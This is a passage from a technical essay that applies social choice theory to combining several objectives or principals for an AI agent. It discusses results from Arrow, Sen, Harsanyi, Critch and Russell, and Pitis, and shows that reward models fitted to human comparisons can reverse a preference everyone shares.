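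The simplest remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, so that other agents can't affect how A and B compare. But whoever fixes the scales also decides how much safety a task per hour is worth. If speed runs from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 100, A beats B by 1.5 to 1.4, but extending the speed scale to 40 makes B win by 0.8 to 0.75.

### What comparable scores add

Arrow considered only rules that use rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to rules that use numerical utilities, and studied the consequences of different assumptions about which comparisons of utility between people make sense.

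Replacing rankings with numerical scores is not enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose A leads B by 2 tasks an hour, and B leads A by 10 points of safety. If no one knows how many points of safety a task is worth, evaluators could equally well multiply all the speeds by 100, which would turn A's lead into 200. A rule whose result must stay the same under every such rescaling can use only the direction of each lead. A ranking contains the same information, so the theorem still applies and one objective has to be a dictator.

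More rules become possible once evaluators can compare scores across objectives. Hall and colleagues show which rules remain under each assumption, given the weak Pareto condition, independence for scores, and a continuity condition that prevents tiny changes in scores from reversing a clear ranking. They write in terms of costs to people, which the table translates into scores.

| What evaluators can compare across objectives | Rules that remain |
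|---|---|
| Nothing | One objective decides |
| Sizes of gains and losses | Weighted sums |
| Levels only, such as "its safety is worse than its speed" | With objectives treated alike, the score in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
| Both levels and sizes | The average, with a possible adjustment for inequality |

(John Harsanyi also derived weighted sums, but from assumptions about choice under risk.)

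Which option wins can depend on how scores are compared across objectives. In one example, speed is scored from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 100, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Option A then scores 1 on speed and 0.5 on safety, while option B scores 0.8 and 0.6. A wins if the scores are added (1.5 to 1.4), but B wins if each option is judged by its lowest score (0.6 to 0.5).

If evaluators cannot compare the objectives at all, they can still avoid a dictator by relaxing independence and letting the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark. For this case, Hall and colleagues recommend multiplying each option's gains over the benchmark, as in Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. With a benchmark of (0, 0), A scores 10 × 50 = 500 and B scores 8 × 60 = 480. Measuring speed in tasks per day would multiply both scores by 24, so A would still lead, and adding more agents would not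 change the order of A and B either. But changing the benchmark to a fallback agent at (5, 40) puts B ahead, with 3 × 20 = 60 to A's 5 × 10 = 50.

Using grades also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, and it doesn't require exact numbers. Suppose evaluators grade each agent on three objectives as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and rank the agents by their median grade. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It works only if "good" for safety means as much as "good" for cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies if voters may have very different standards for the same grade.

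A shared unit does not by itself make scores comparable. Task success and data leaks can both be measured as percentages, but few people think a one-percentage-point increase in success makes up for the same increase in leaks.

### The dispute over engineering design

Arrow thought his social choice framework was useful for decisions with several criteria, and in 1986 he and Hervé Raynaud published a book about such decisions in industry. George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that Arrow's theorem made some popular design methods logically inconsistent. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design.

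Hazelrigg was partly addressing a different problem from Scott and Antonsson. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, point out that he was concerned with combining customers' preferences, and they with combining a design's performances on several criteria. Jacobs and colleagues then restate the theorem for performances and illustrate it with three designs for a production process, here called K, L and M. The table shows each design's mark out of 5, with points for its rank in brackets.

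| Criterion | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 (2) | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Safety | 5 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Controllability | 4 (2) | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Revenue | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) |
| Total | 14 (8) | 13 (9) | 11 (7) |

K wins on marks, but L wins on ranks. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the reversal to a violation of independence. This criticism applies fairly to the rank points, but the marks have fixed meanings, from 1 for "inadequate" to 5 for "excellent", so their totals do not depend on which other designs are in the table. The ranks do not show that K's safety is excellent and L's is inadequate. The example is therefore a better argument against ranks than against adding scores.

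Scott and Antonsson argue that nearly all engineering criteria favour less of something, more of it, or an amount close to a target. Such preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that options get steadily worse on either side of the best one. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting is guaranteed to produce no cycles only if they all line the options up in the same order. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gives a counterexample with four engines. The ranking is a, b, c, d on low weight; c, b, d, a on power-to-weight; and d, a, b, c on cost. Each criterion is simple, but majority voting produces a cycle in which a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, each on two of the three criteria.

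Maarten Franssen replied to Scott and Antonsson that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as social choice, so Arrow's theorem applies in full. It applies even though criteria, unlike voters, usually differ in importance, because Arrow's conditions don't require equal treatment. A rule that gives safety three votes and speed two is still subject to the theorem.

The better objection is that a designer can often compare objectives, judging for example that ten points of safety are worth more than two tasks an hour, because both matter to the same project. Nobody is in a similar position to say how much of one person's happiness makes up for another's loss. If the designer's judgement is sound, it supplies the comparisons that Arrow's framework leaves out, and the theorem does not prevent a reasonable overall ranking.

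Defenders of the theorem can answer that a designer who can judge every trade-off already has an overall ranking, so the weights only describe that ranking and don't help a designer who lacks one. This is a fair point against anyone who expects to get the right trade-offs from a formula. But designers often know some trade-offs and can use them to work out others. For example, a designer who is sure how agents A and B compare can infer a range of acceptable weights and apply it to a hundred other agents.

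Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists who share criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope may still weigh them differently, so more than one choice can be defensible. Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem and concluded that there is no acceptable way to choose if only rankings are available. According to Gaertner, Okasha preferred to avoid this result by using numbers that can be compared across criteria. Bayesians, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Jacob Stegenga objected that for criteria such as simplicity, scientists mostly have only rankings, which they cannot compare across criteria. AI evaluators may be somewhere in between, with precise scores but only rough views about their relative value.

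Other critics reject the demand for a rule that covers every combination of rankings. Susan Hurley argued, about moral values, that criteria, unlike voters, cannot change how they rank the options. Similarly, once evaluators have measured the safety of four agents, the safety ranking is fixed, and they need a rule only for the rankings they have. But an organisation that publishes a leaderboard usually chooses its formula before it knows which agents will enter, so it needs a rule that works for many possible results.

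Non-dictatorship also looks different when the voters are objectives. It would be objectionable for one person always to get their way, but a company might reasonably give safety absolute priority. Scott and Antonsson reject dictatorship by one criterion as irrational. Absolute priority does have a serious drawback, since the company would give up any amount of success for the smallest measurable gain in safety.

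The case for comparability is weaker when the objectives represent people. If a developer fits reward models to many people's rankings, weighing one model against another means weighing people against each other, which is the problem Arrow had in mind.

### When everyone agrees and it may still be wrong

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that weak Pareto, which may seem the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom.

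There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content, and two possible readers. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude have to read it.

| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
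| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Suppose each person may decide whether they themselves read the book when the alternative is that nobody does.

1. Prude prefers not to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Lewd prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so by weak Pareto "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Together these give the cycle that Econlib describes, in which every outcome ranks below another. If each person exercises their freedom, Lewd reads the book, although both prefer that Prude read it. Sen's result needs only weak Pareto, an unrestricted domain, a ranking without cycles, and at least two people who each have the final say over one pair of outcomes. It does not use Arrow's independence condition.

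One reply is to restrict the domain of preferences. Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about each other's affairs. If Prude and Lewd cared only about their own reading, there would be no conflict. But people do have such preferences, and a rule for real groups has to handle them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom and expresses doubt that restricting preferences would easily resolve it.

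Another reply is that people can give up their rights by agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would get an outcome they prefer. On this view, Sen's condition misdescribes rights, because it gives each person the final say even when they would rather trade it away. But the agreement may be hard to enforce, since someone would have to check that Prude reads the book. Others would apply the Pareto condition only to the choice of a system of rights, and leave individual decisions to the people who hold those rights.

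Sen drew the more radical conclusion that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto condition. In his example, Prude and Lewd both prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, but Prude wants to stop Lewd enjoying it and Lewd wants to impose it on Prude. A rule that uses only their rankings cannot take these reasons into account.

A conflict of this kind can arise when an agent has several principals, but not between the agent's success and its safety, because neither objective has private affairs. In an example from Gibbard, Alice wants her house blue and hates red, while her neighbour Bob wants his green and hates yellow. They dislike each other so much that both would rather Alice's house were red and Bob's yellow than that each had their favourite colour. An agent that managed both houses could either let each owner choose the colour of their own walls or satisfy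 the Pareto condition by painting Alice's house red and Bob's yellow.

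## From unanimity to weighted sums

If every principal prefers one option to another, an agent that serves all of them should normally prefer it too. Although people rarely agree about everything, this condition greatly restricts how the agent can rank options when they are lotteries. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the principals and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, a group that meets this condition must rank options by a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

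### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four premises.

1. Each principal's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A utility function Uᵢ therefore represents them, and the value of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes.
2. The group's preferences, on which the agent acts, satisfy the same axioms, with utility function U.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
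4. If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

U = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Suppose outcome X gives Alice and Bob utilities of (10, 0), Y gives (0, 10) and Z gives (5, 5). Each of them is indifferent between Z and a fair coin toss between X and Y, so the group must be indifferent too. The group also maximises expected utility, so it must value Z, like the toss, at the average of its values for X and Y. If it rates X and Y equally, it must rate Z the same, even though Z gives Alice and Bob equal utility.

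The general proof follows the same steps.

1. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every principal the same expected utility have the same value for the group. Group utility is therefore a function f of the list (U₁, …, Uₙ).
2. The available lists form a convex set, for the same reason as the score vectors of mixture policies.
3. Mixing two lotteries also mixes their values for the group. So f(αx + (1 − α)y) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(y) for any available lists x and y and any α between 0 and 1.
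4. A function on a convex set that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The earlier argument from mixture policies shows that weights exist for each Pareto-optimal policy, but different policies may need different weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for every comparison the group makes. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it concerns one fixed set of individual preferences, though Mongin (1994) proves a counterpart for rules that cover many possible sets of preferences.

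As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, Harsanyi used the indifference version of the Pareto condition, which requires only that the group be indifferent whenever all the principals are. This permits negative weights, so even a malicious group with U = −U₁ − U₂ satisfies it. To get positive weights, we must also require the group to prefer an option to any other that it dominates. Pitis (2023) deliberately keeps the weak version in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, to let the group go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.

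### What the weights mean

The theorem does not determine the weights. It does not even give "equal weights" a definite meaning, because a utility function has no natural scale. Someone must first decide how the principals' utility scales compare before we can say that the agent treats the principals equally.

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount Amartya Sen's criticism that it has little relevance to social ethics. A common form of this criticism is that the utilities describe choices under risk and may not measure well-being. Suppose half a cake is worth 20 to Alice and a whole one 30. She is then indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-thirds chance of a whole one, but half a cake may not make her two-thirds as happy as a whole one. This objection is serious for a moral theory that claims to add up happiness,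 but it matters less for an agent whose principals only need weights they can all accept, and who can bargain over them.

### Fair chances

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the group should maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent has one dose of medicine, and Alice and Bob need it equally. Giving it to Alice yields utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to Bob yields (0, 1). If the group is indifferent between these outcomes, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving the dose to Alice. But many people would think the toss better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

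Harsanyi replied that people who decide for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than people who decide for themselves, so the axioms apply to groups too. Suppose a group were exempt and preferred a coin toss to either certain outcome, and the coin landed in Alice's favour. The agent would then have to choose between giving her the dose and tossing again. If it considered only the options ahead, it would keep tossing forever.

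An agent that remembers Bob has had his chance can stop after one toss, but its preferences then depend on the past as well as the options ahead of it. Another possibility is to count "Bob loses after a fair toss" and "Bob loses because the agent passed him over" as different outcomes. The group can then prefer the toss without violating the axioms, but someone has to decide how much fairness is worth.

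Valuing equality in the outcome itself conflicts with a different premise. In the earlier example with policies A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), a group that judges each run by the lower of its two scores prefers C to an even mixture of A and B. The group maximises expected utility, with the lower score as its utility function. But if the scores are Alice's and Bob's utilities, each of them expects 5 from the mixture and 4 from C, so the group would choose an option that both consider worse.

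### A bet over a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens without the premise of shared probabilities. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

| Policy | Value to Alice, by her beliefs | Value to Bob, by his beliefs |
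|---|---|---|
| Share the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Give it all to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The last policy is in effect a bet on the colour, and both principals prefer it to sharing. But no robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights will carry it out. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, sharing scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, the robot therefore gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and shares if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between sharing and giving Alice everything, but Bob would still get at most 20. At exactly 1/3, the tie is between sharing and giving Bob everything,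 so Alice would get at most 20.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Before anyone sees the cake, equal weights give the bet a score of 27 and sharing a score of 20, if we calculate each principal's score from that principal's own beliefs. The problem arises when the robot applies the same weights again after observing the colour.

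### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two such principals exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses an action that maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁ + w₂ P₂(o) E₂.

Here Pⱼ(o) is the probability that principal j assigned in advance to everything the agent has observed, given the actions the agent took. Eⱼ is the utility that principal j would expect from the action under its own model of the world. The agent multiplies each principal's weight by Pⱼ(o).

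Suppose the weights start at 1:1 and the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the weights become 9:1, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to sum to 1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, Bob gets it for the same reason.

A smaller disagreement might not change the decision. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights after red would be 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice everything would score only 18, so the robot would share. In this example, the bet is worth making only if each principal is more than two-thirds sure of winning.

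The proof treats the disagreement as if a coin toss with probabilities w₁ and w₂ had secretly decided whether Alice's world or Bob's world is real. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises expected utility in this combined world for some choice of weights. The probability of each principal's world is the weight on that principal's utility, so when Bayes' rule raises the probability of Alice's world from 1/2 to 0.9 after seeing red, the weight on her utility rises with it. If the principals share all their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

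Over a long period, small differences in forecasting can change the weights greatly. Suppose Alice always gives rain a 60% chance and Bob always gives it 50%. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, the weights move from 1:1 to about 7.5:1 in Alice's favour. After 600 rainy days out of 1,000, they are more than 500 million to one. Bob has lost practically all influence over the agent, even if rain has nothing to do with what he wants from it. He accepted the arrangement because he expected the same thing to happen to Alice. The weights would shift far more slowly if Bob learned from the weather, since his forecasts would approach hers.

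The theorem assumes that the agent remembers everything and that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might become less confident on learning that Bob is 90% sure of the opposite. The principals must also keep to the arrangement afterwards, even though Bob has a strong reason to demand a new robot when the red cake arrives.

Joint ownership of AI systems is the motive for this work. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two countries that could share a powerful system or race to build separate ones. They are more likely to agree to share if each expects to win the bets built into the shared system. But once those bets are settled, one country controls most of the system, and the agreement would then be hardest to enforce.

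### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the colour, which raises the question of whether an agent should give their unanimity any weight. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to endorse the shared preference.

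His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modernising neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which will be somewhat convenient and leave the old way of life intact. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees, and everyone does. But at least one group is wrong about the bridge's effects and would oppose it if it knew them.

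Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for preferring one option, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, namely their beliefs and values. If people have opposing beliefs and opposing values, their reasons do not together justify the option they all support. Nobody in the example is irrational. Mongin shows that when two expected utility maximisers have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity between them.

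Harsanyi's theorem also fails in this setting. Mongin describes a theorem about groups that must, like their members, have one probability for each event and one utility function, and must respect every unanimous preference. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, either no such group preference exists or one member dictates the group's probabilities or utilities. Critch and Russell keep the Pareto condition and drop the requirement that the agent have a single set of beliefs, whereas Mongin would restrict the Pareto condition.

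A simple argument supports Mongin in the cake example. If the cake is red with probability q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob, for a total of 30. Sharing gives them 40 in total. So whatever value of q an onlooker believes, they would expect the bet to be worth less than 20 to at least one of the two, who would do better by sharing.

Unanimity can be unreliable even when disagreement is excluded. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who has drawn a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew white too. If both give this answer, they agree that an even total is unlikely, but the observer can infer that both drew white and the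 total is certainly even. An agent that averaged its principals' probabilities would wrongly conclude that an even total is unlikely. The two people would have worked out that the total was even if they had told each other their answers, which is why it matters that Critch and Russell assume the principals already know each other's beliefs.

### The no-betting condition

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) begins with two trades. In the first, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap so that each has two of their favourite fruit. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds, and Bill thinks it is one-third. The mathematics is the same in both trades, with states of the world taking the place of fruit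 in the second. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, while Alice and Bob differ only in taste.

Their remedy adds a requirement to ordinary dominance. A new option no-betting Pareto dominates an old one if

1. everyone whom the change affects prefers the new option, according to their own beliefs, and
2. there is a single probability distribution under which all of them would still prefer it.

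Trade between people with different beliefs can meet both requirements. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance but can't afford the risk. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance, and he puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry's expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal would appeal to both of them at any shared probability above 1/6, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

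Requirement 2 can be stated equivalently in terms of weighted sums. For every set of non-negative weights on the affected people's utilities, not all zero, the weighted sum must be higher under the new option than under the old one in at least one state of the world. The cake bet fails with equal weights of 1/2, because its weighted sum is 15 whether the cake is red or green, while sharing gives 20. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a pure bet, which starts from holdings that do not depend on the state of the world, can never meet the requirement if the people have ordinary attitudes to money and do not seek risk.

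A designer can apply requirement 2 without knowing what anyone believes, because it involves only their utilities. This is a practical advantage, since beliefs are often hard to observe and easy to misreport. The test would also distinguish two robots that behave identically. Suppose Alice enjoys only red cake and Bob only green, with the same values as before for a cake of the right colour. A robot that gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob then passes, since each of them gets 30 instead of 20 when the cake is their colour and loses nothing when it isn't.

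Under this condition, the bet no longer counts as better than sharing the original cake. Sharing doesn't dominate the bet either, so both policies remain acceptable and the designer has to choose on other grounds. Sharing seems the better default for protecting both principals, who can still bet with each other separately if they want to.

The condition is also lenient, because the shared probability need not be one that anybody holds. If a whole cake were worth 50, the bet would meet the condition, since a probability of 1/2 makes it worth 25 to each person. But by Alice's beliefs, Bob would expect only 5. Gilboa and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, under which everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. This bet would fail it. They defend the lenient version as the smallest change that excludes clear cases of betting. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting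 Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may be too narrow for people who do not have precise probabilities.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that people treat probabilities and utilities differently in practice. We ask experts how likely a flood is, and we criticise wishful thinking, but we don't ask experts whether we like apples. They make this point in reply to a possible objection to the whole approach, that economists infer probabilities and utilities together from people's choices, so both are just parts of a description of preference.

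### Principals with different patience

Principals can agree on every probability and still differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives the following values.

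| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. The next morning, an agent that again adds the totals with equal weights faces the same table, so it plays again. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

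The agent can keep to its original plan if it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one day, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. The ratio of the work weight to the play weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step, from 1:1 at the start to 1.8⁵, or about 19:1, after five steps. The days all look alike, so the agent has to remember how far it is into the plan, or at least the current weights.

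Pitis proves that the problem is general. He considers rules that cover every combination of individual preferences, including different discount factors, and respond to each individual's preferences. No such rule can produce a group preference that depends only on the present state and future policy and also satisfies the expected utility axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences.

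Suppose two possible futures differ by an amount D on objective 1 and are equal on objective 2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's values for the two futures differ by w₁D once the future begins. One step earlier, dynamic consistency lets us write this difference as γw₁D, where γ is the group's discount factor. But the difference on objective 1 is then γ₁D, where γ₁ is that objective's discount factor, so Harsanyi's theorem also gives w₁γ₁D. Therefore γ = γ₁. The same argument for objective 2 gives γ = γ₂, which is impossible if the two discount factors differ.

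The agent can fix this by letting the weights depend on history, as in the example. Pitis shows that it needs to store only one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole past. The update is similar to the one for the cake, where the agent multiplied each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to the observations, except that the agent now multiplies by a discount factor. Under both rules, the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, whatever the principals would prefer later.

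Judging the whole plan from the first step eventually leaves the impatient objective with almost no influence. After 20 steps, work outweighs play by about 127,000 to one. If the objectives belong to people, the impatient person will still want things on day 20 and may not feel bound by a plan that ignores them. Pitis argues against letting the first moment decide everything over a long horizon, because later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

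He suggests two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every so many steps, or it can gradually blend the accumulated weights with fresh ones, which he calls historical discounting. In one test, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps from immediate play towards occasional play. By the standards of the first day, sticking to the first plan forever is worth 3.200, using only fresh weights each day is worth 2.635, and a blend that keeps 90% of the accumulated weights at each step is worth 3.105. With the blend, the agent still settles into playing every tenth day, as its later preferences require. The blend thus keeps most of the benefit of planning ahead, at least in this small example.

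Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount rate that everyone should use. If there were, a designer could apply it to all the objectives and the impossibility would disappear, much as a single correct probability would settle the bet over the cake.

### What one reward function can express

Developers usually train a reinforcement learning agent with a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when several objectives share a discount factor, a designer can combine them into one such reward only as a weighted sum. If a single Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining the objectives, then a weighted sum of the individual rewards gives that order too.

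No single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by the lower of their two expected scores. Suppose policy A has expected scores (10, 0) and policy B has (0, 10). The designer's ranking gives A and B 0 each, and gives an even mixture of them 5. But under any single reward, the expected total for the mixture is the average of the totals for A and B, so a reward that ranks A and B equally must rank the mixture equally with them.

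The result closely resembles Harsanyi's theorem but does not follow directly from it. Harsanyi's theorem covers all lotteries over outcomes, whereas an agent can produce only those that some policy generates in its environment. Skalse and Abate show that the conclusion still holds under this restriction.

Apart from special cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest score, they rule out four common rules:

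- ranking policies by one objective and using the next only to break ties
- ranking policies by their lowest score
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
- raising one objective to a threshold and then maximising another

A very large weight on safety only approximates absolute priority for it. With a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on success, a policy that loses 0.0005 on safety and gains 1 on success still scores 0.5 higher overall. This may be harmless if differences that small are only noise, but it is a problem if safety is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, because a loss of 0.0005 then means one extra catastrophe in 2,000 runs.

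The theorem depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order. If it only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a single reward would always be enough, provided the policy picks a definite action in each state, because the designer could reward the agent for taking those actions. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

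A designer who wants one of the excluded rules can still use an algorithm that handles several rewards directly, such as the constraint methods described earlier. Pitis shows that when the objectives have different discount factors, a single Markovian reward cannot in general express even their weighted sum.

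## Unanimity in reward models learned from many people

Harsanyi's theorem takes utility functions as given, but developers of language models rarely have them. Instead, they fit a single reward model to many people's choices between pairs of answers. Even if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model may give the preferred answer the lower reward. This can happen even when the developer knows everyone's full ranking and finds the best possible fit.

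### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. This is the Bradley-Terry model. To fit it, the developer chooses the rewards that minimise the total, over all recorded comparisons, of

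log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer is far ahead, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer pulls ahead.

Suppose 70% of the choices favour the first of two answers. The best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether everyone picks the first answer 70% of the time or 70 people in 100 always pick it. Fitting the model estimates a shared opinion from noisy choices in the first case, but resolves a disagreement between people in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that therefore treats reward learning as a voting rule.

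If every answer can have any reward, the rule is a familiar one. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each answer y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other answers z = share of its comparisons that y wins.

The left side rises with r(y), so answers that win more often get higher rewards. Ranking answers by their share of wins is the Borda count on a different scale. This ranking respects unanimity because, if everyone prefers y to z, y beats any third answer at least as often as z does, and y also beats z.

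The method also shares the Borda count's weakness that adding a dominated option can change the winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. Adding a near copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse puts B ahead, because B then wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. Near copies are common because developers sample the answers from a language model, which often gives the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

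### A unanimous preference reversed

Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they cannot give each answer its own separate reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest kind of model that can score such answers. Each answer c has a known feature vector x_c, a list of numbers that could come from the inner layers of a language model. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ · x_c, and training chooses only the weights θ. Each voter also ranks the answers by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights.

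The Pareto condition here is the weak one from Arrow's theorem, so the fitted reward must rank one option above another whenever every voter does. Some linear reward always meets this condition, because any single voter's weights define one that does.

Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of fitting methods can nevertheless violate the condition. Let ℓ(t) be the loss when the rejected answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's by t. The theorem covers every ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. This includes the common choices of Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential loss. For each such loss, there are answers and voters for which the linear reward that minimizes the loss ranks answer b above answer a, even though every voter prefers a.

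The construction starts from three answers with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two-thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. Voters split two to one on every pair, and all of them rank b in the middle, so the best Bradley-Terry fit puts b's reward halfway between the other two. The rewards are 2θ₁ + θ₂ for a, θ₁ + θ₂ for b and 0 for c. For b's reward to be halfway, θ₂ must be 0, so the second feature gets no weight.

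Ge and colleagues then add a near copy of each answer, with a slightly lower first feature. The copy of c also has a slightly higher second feature, so every voter prefers it to c. With the shifts of 0.1 and 0.05 used in the table, the best fit is about θ = (0.42, 0.09).

| Answer | Features | Place for two-thirds of voters | Place for one-third | Share of comparisons won | Fitted linear reward |
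|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0.27 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, and c′ wins far more of its comparisons, but c gets the higher reward.

(The published proof derives the larger group's ranking from weights of (1, 1), which would put c above c′. Weights of (1, 3) give the intended ranking here, so the theorem is unaffected.)

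### Why the restriction matters

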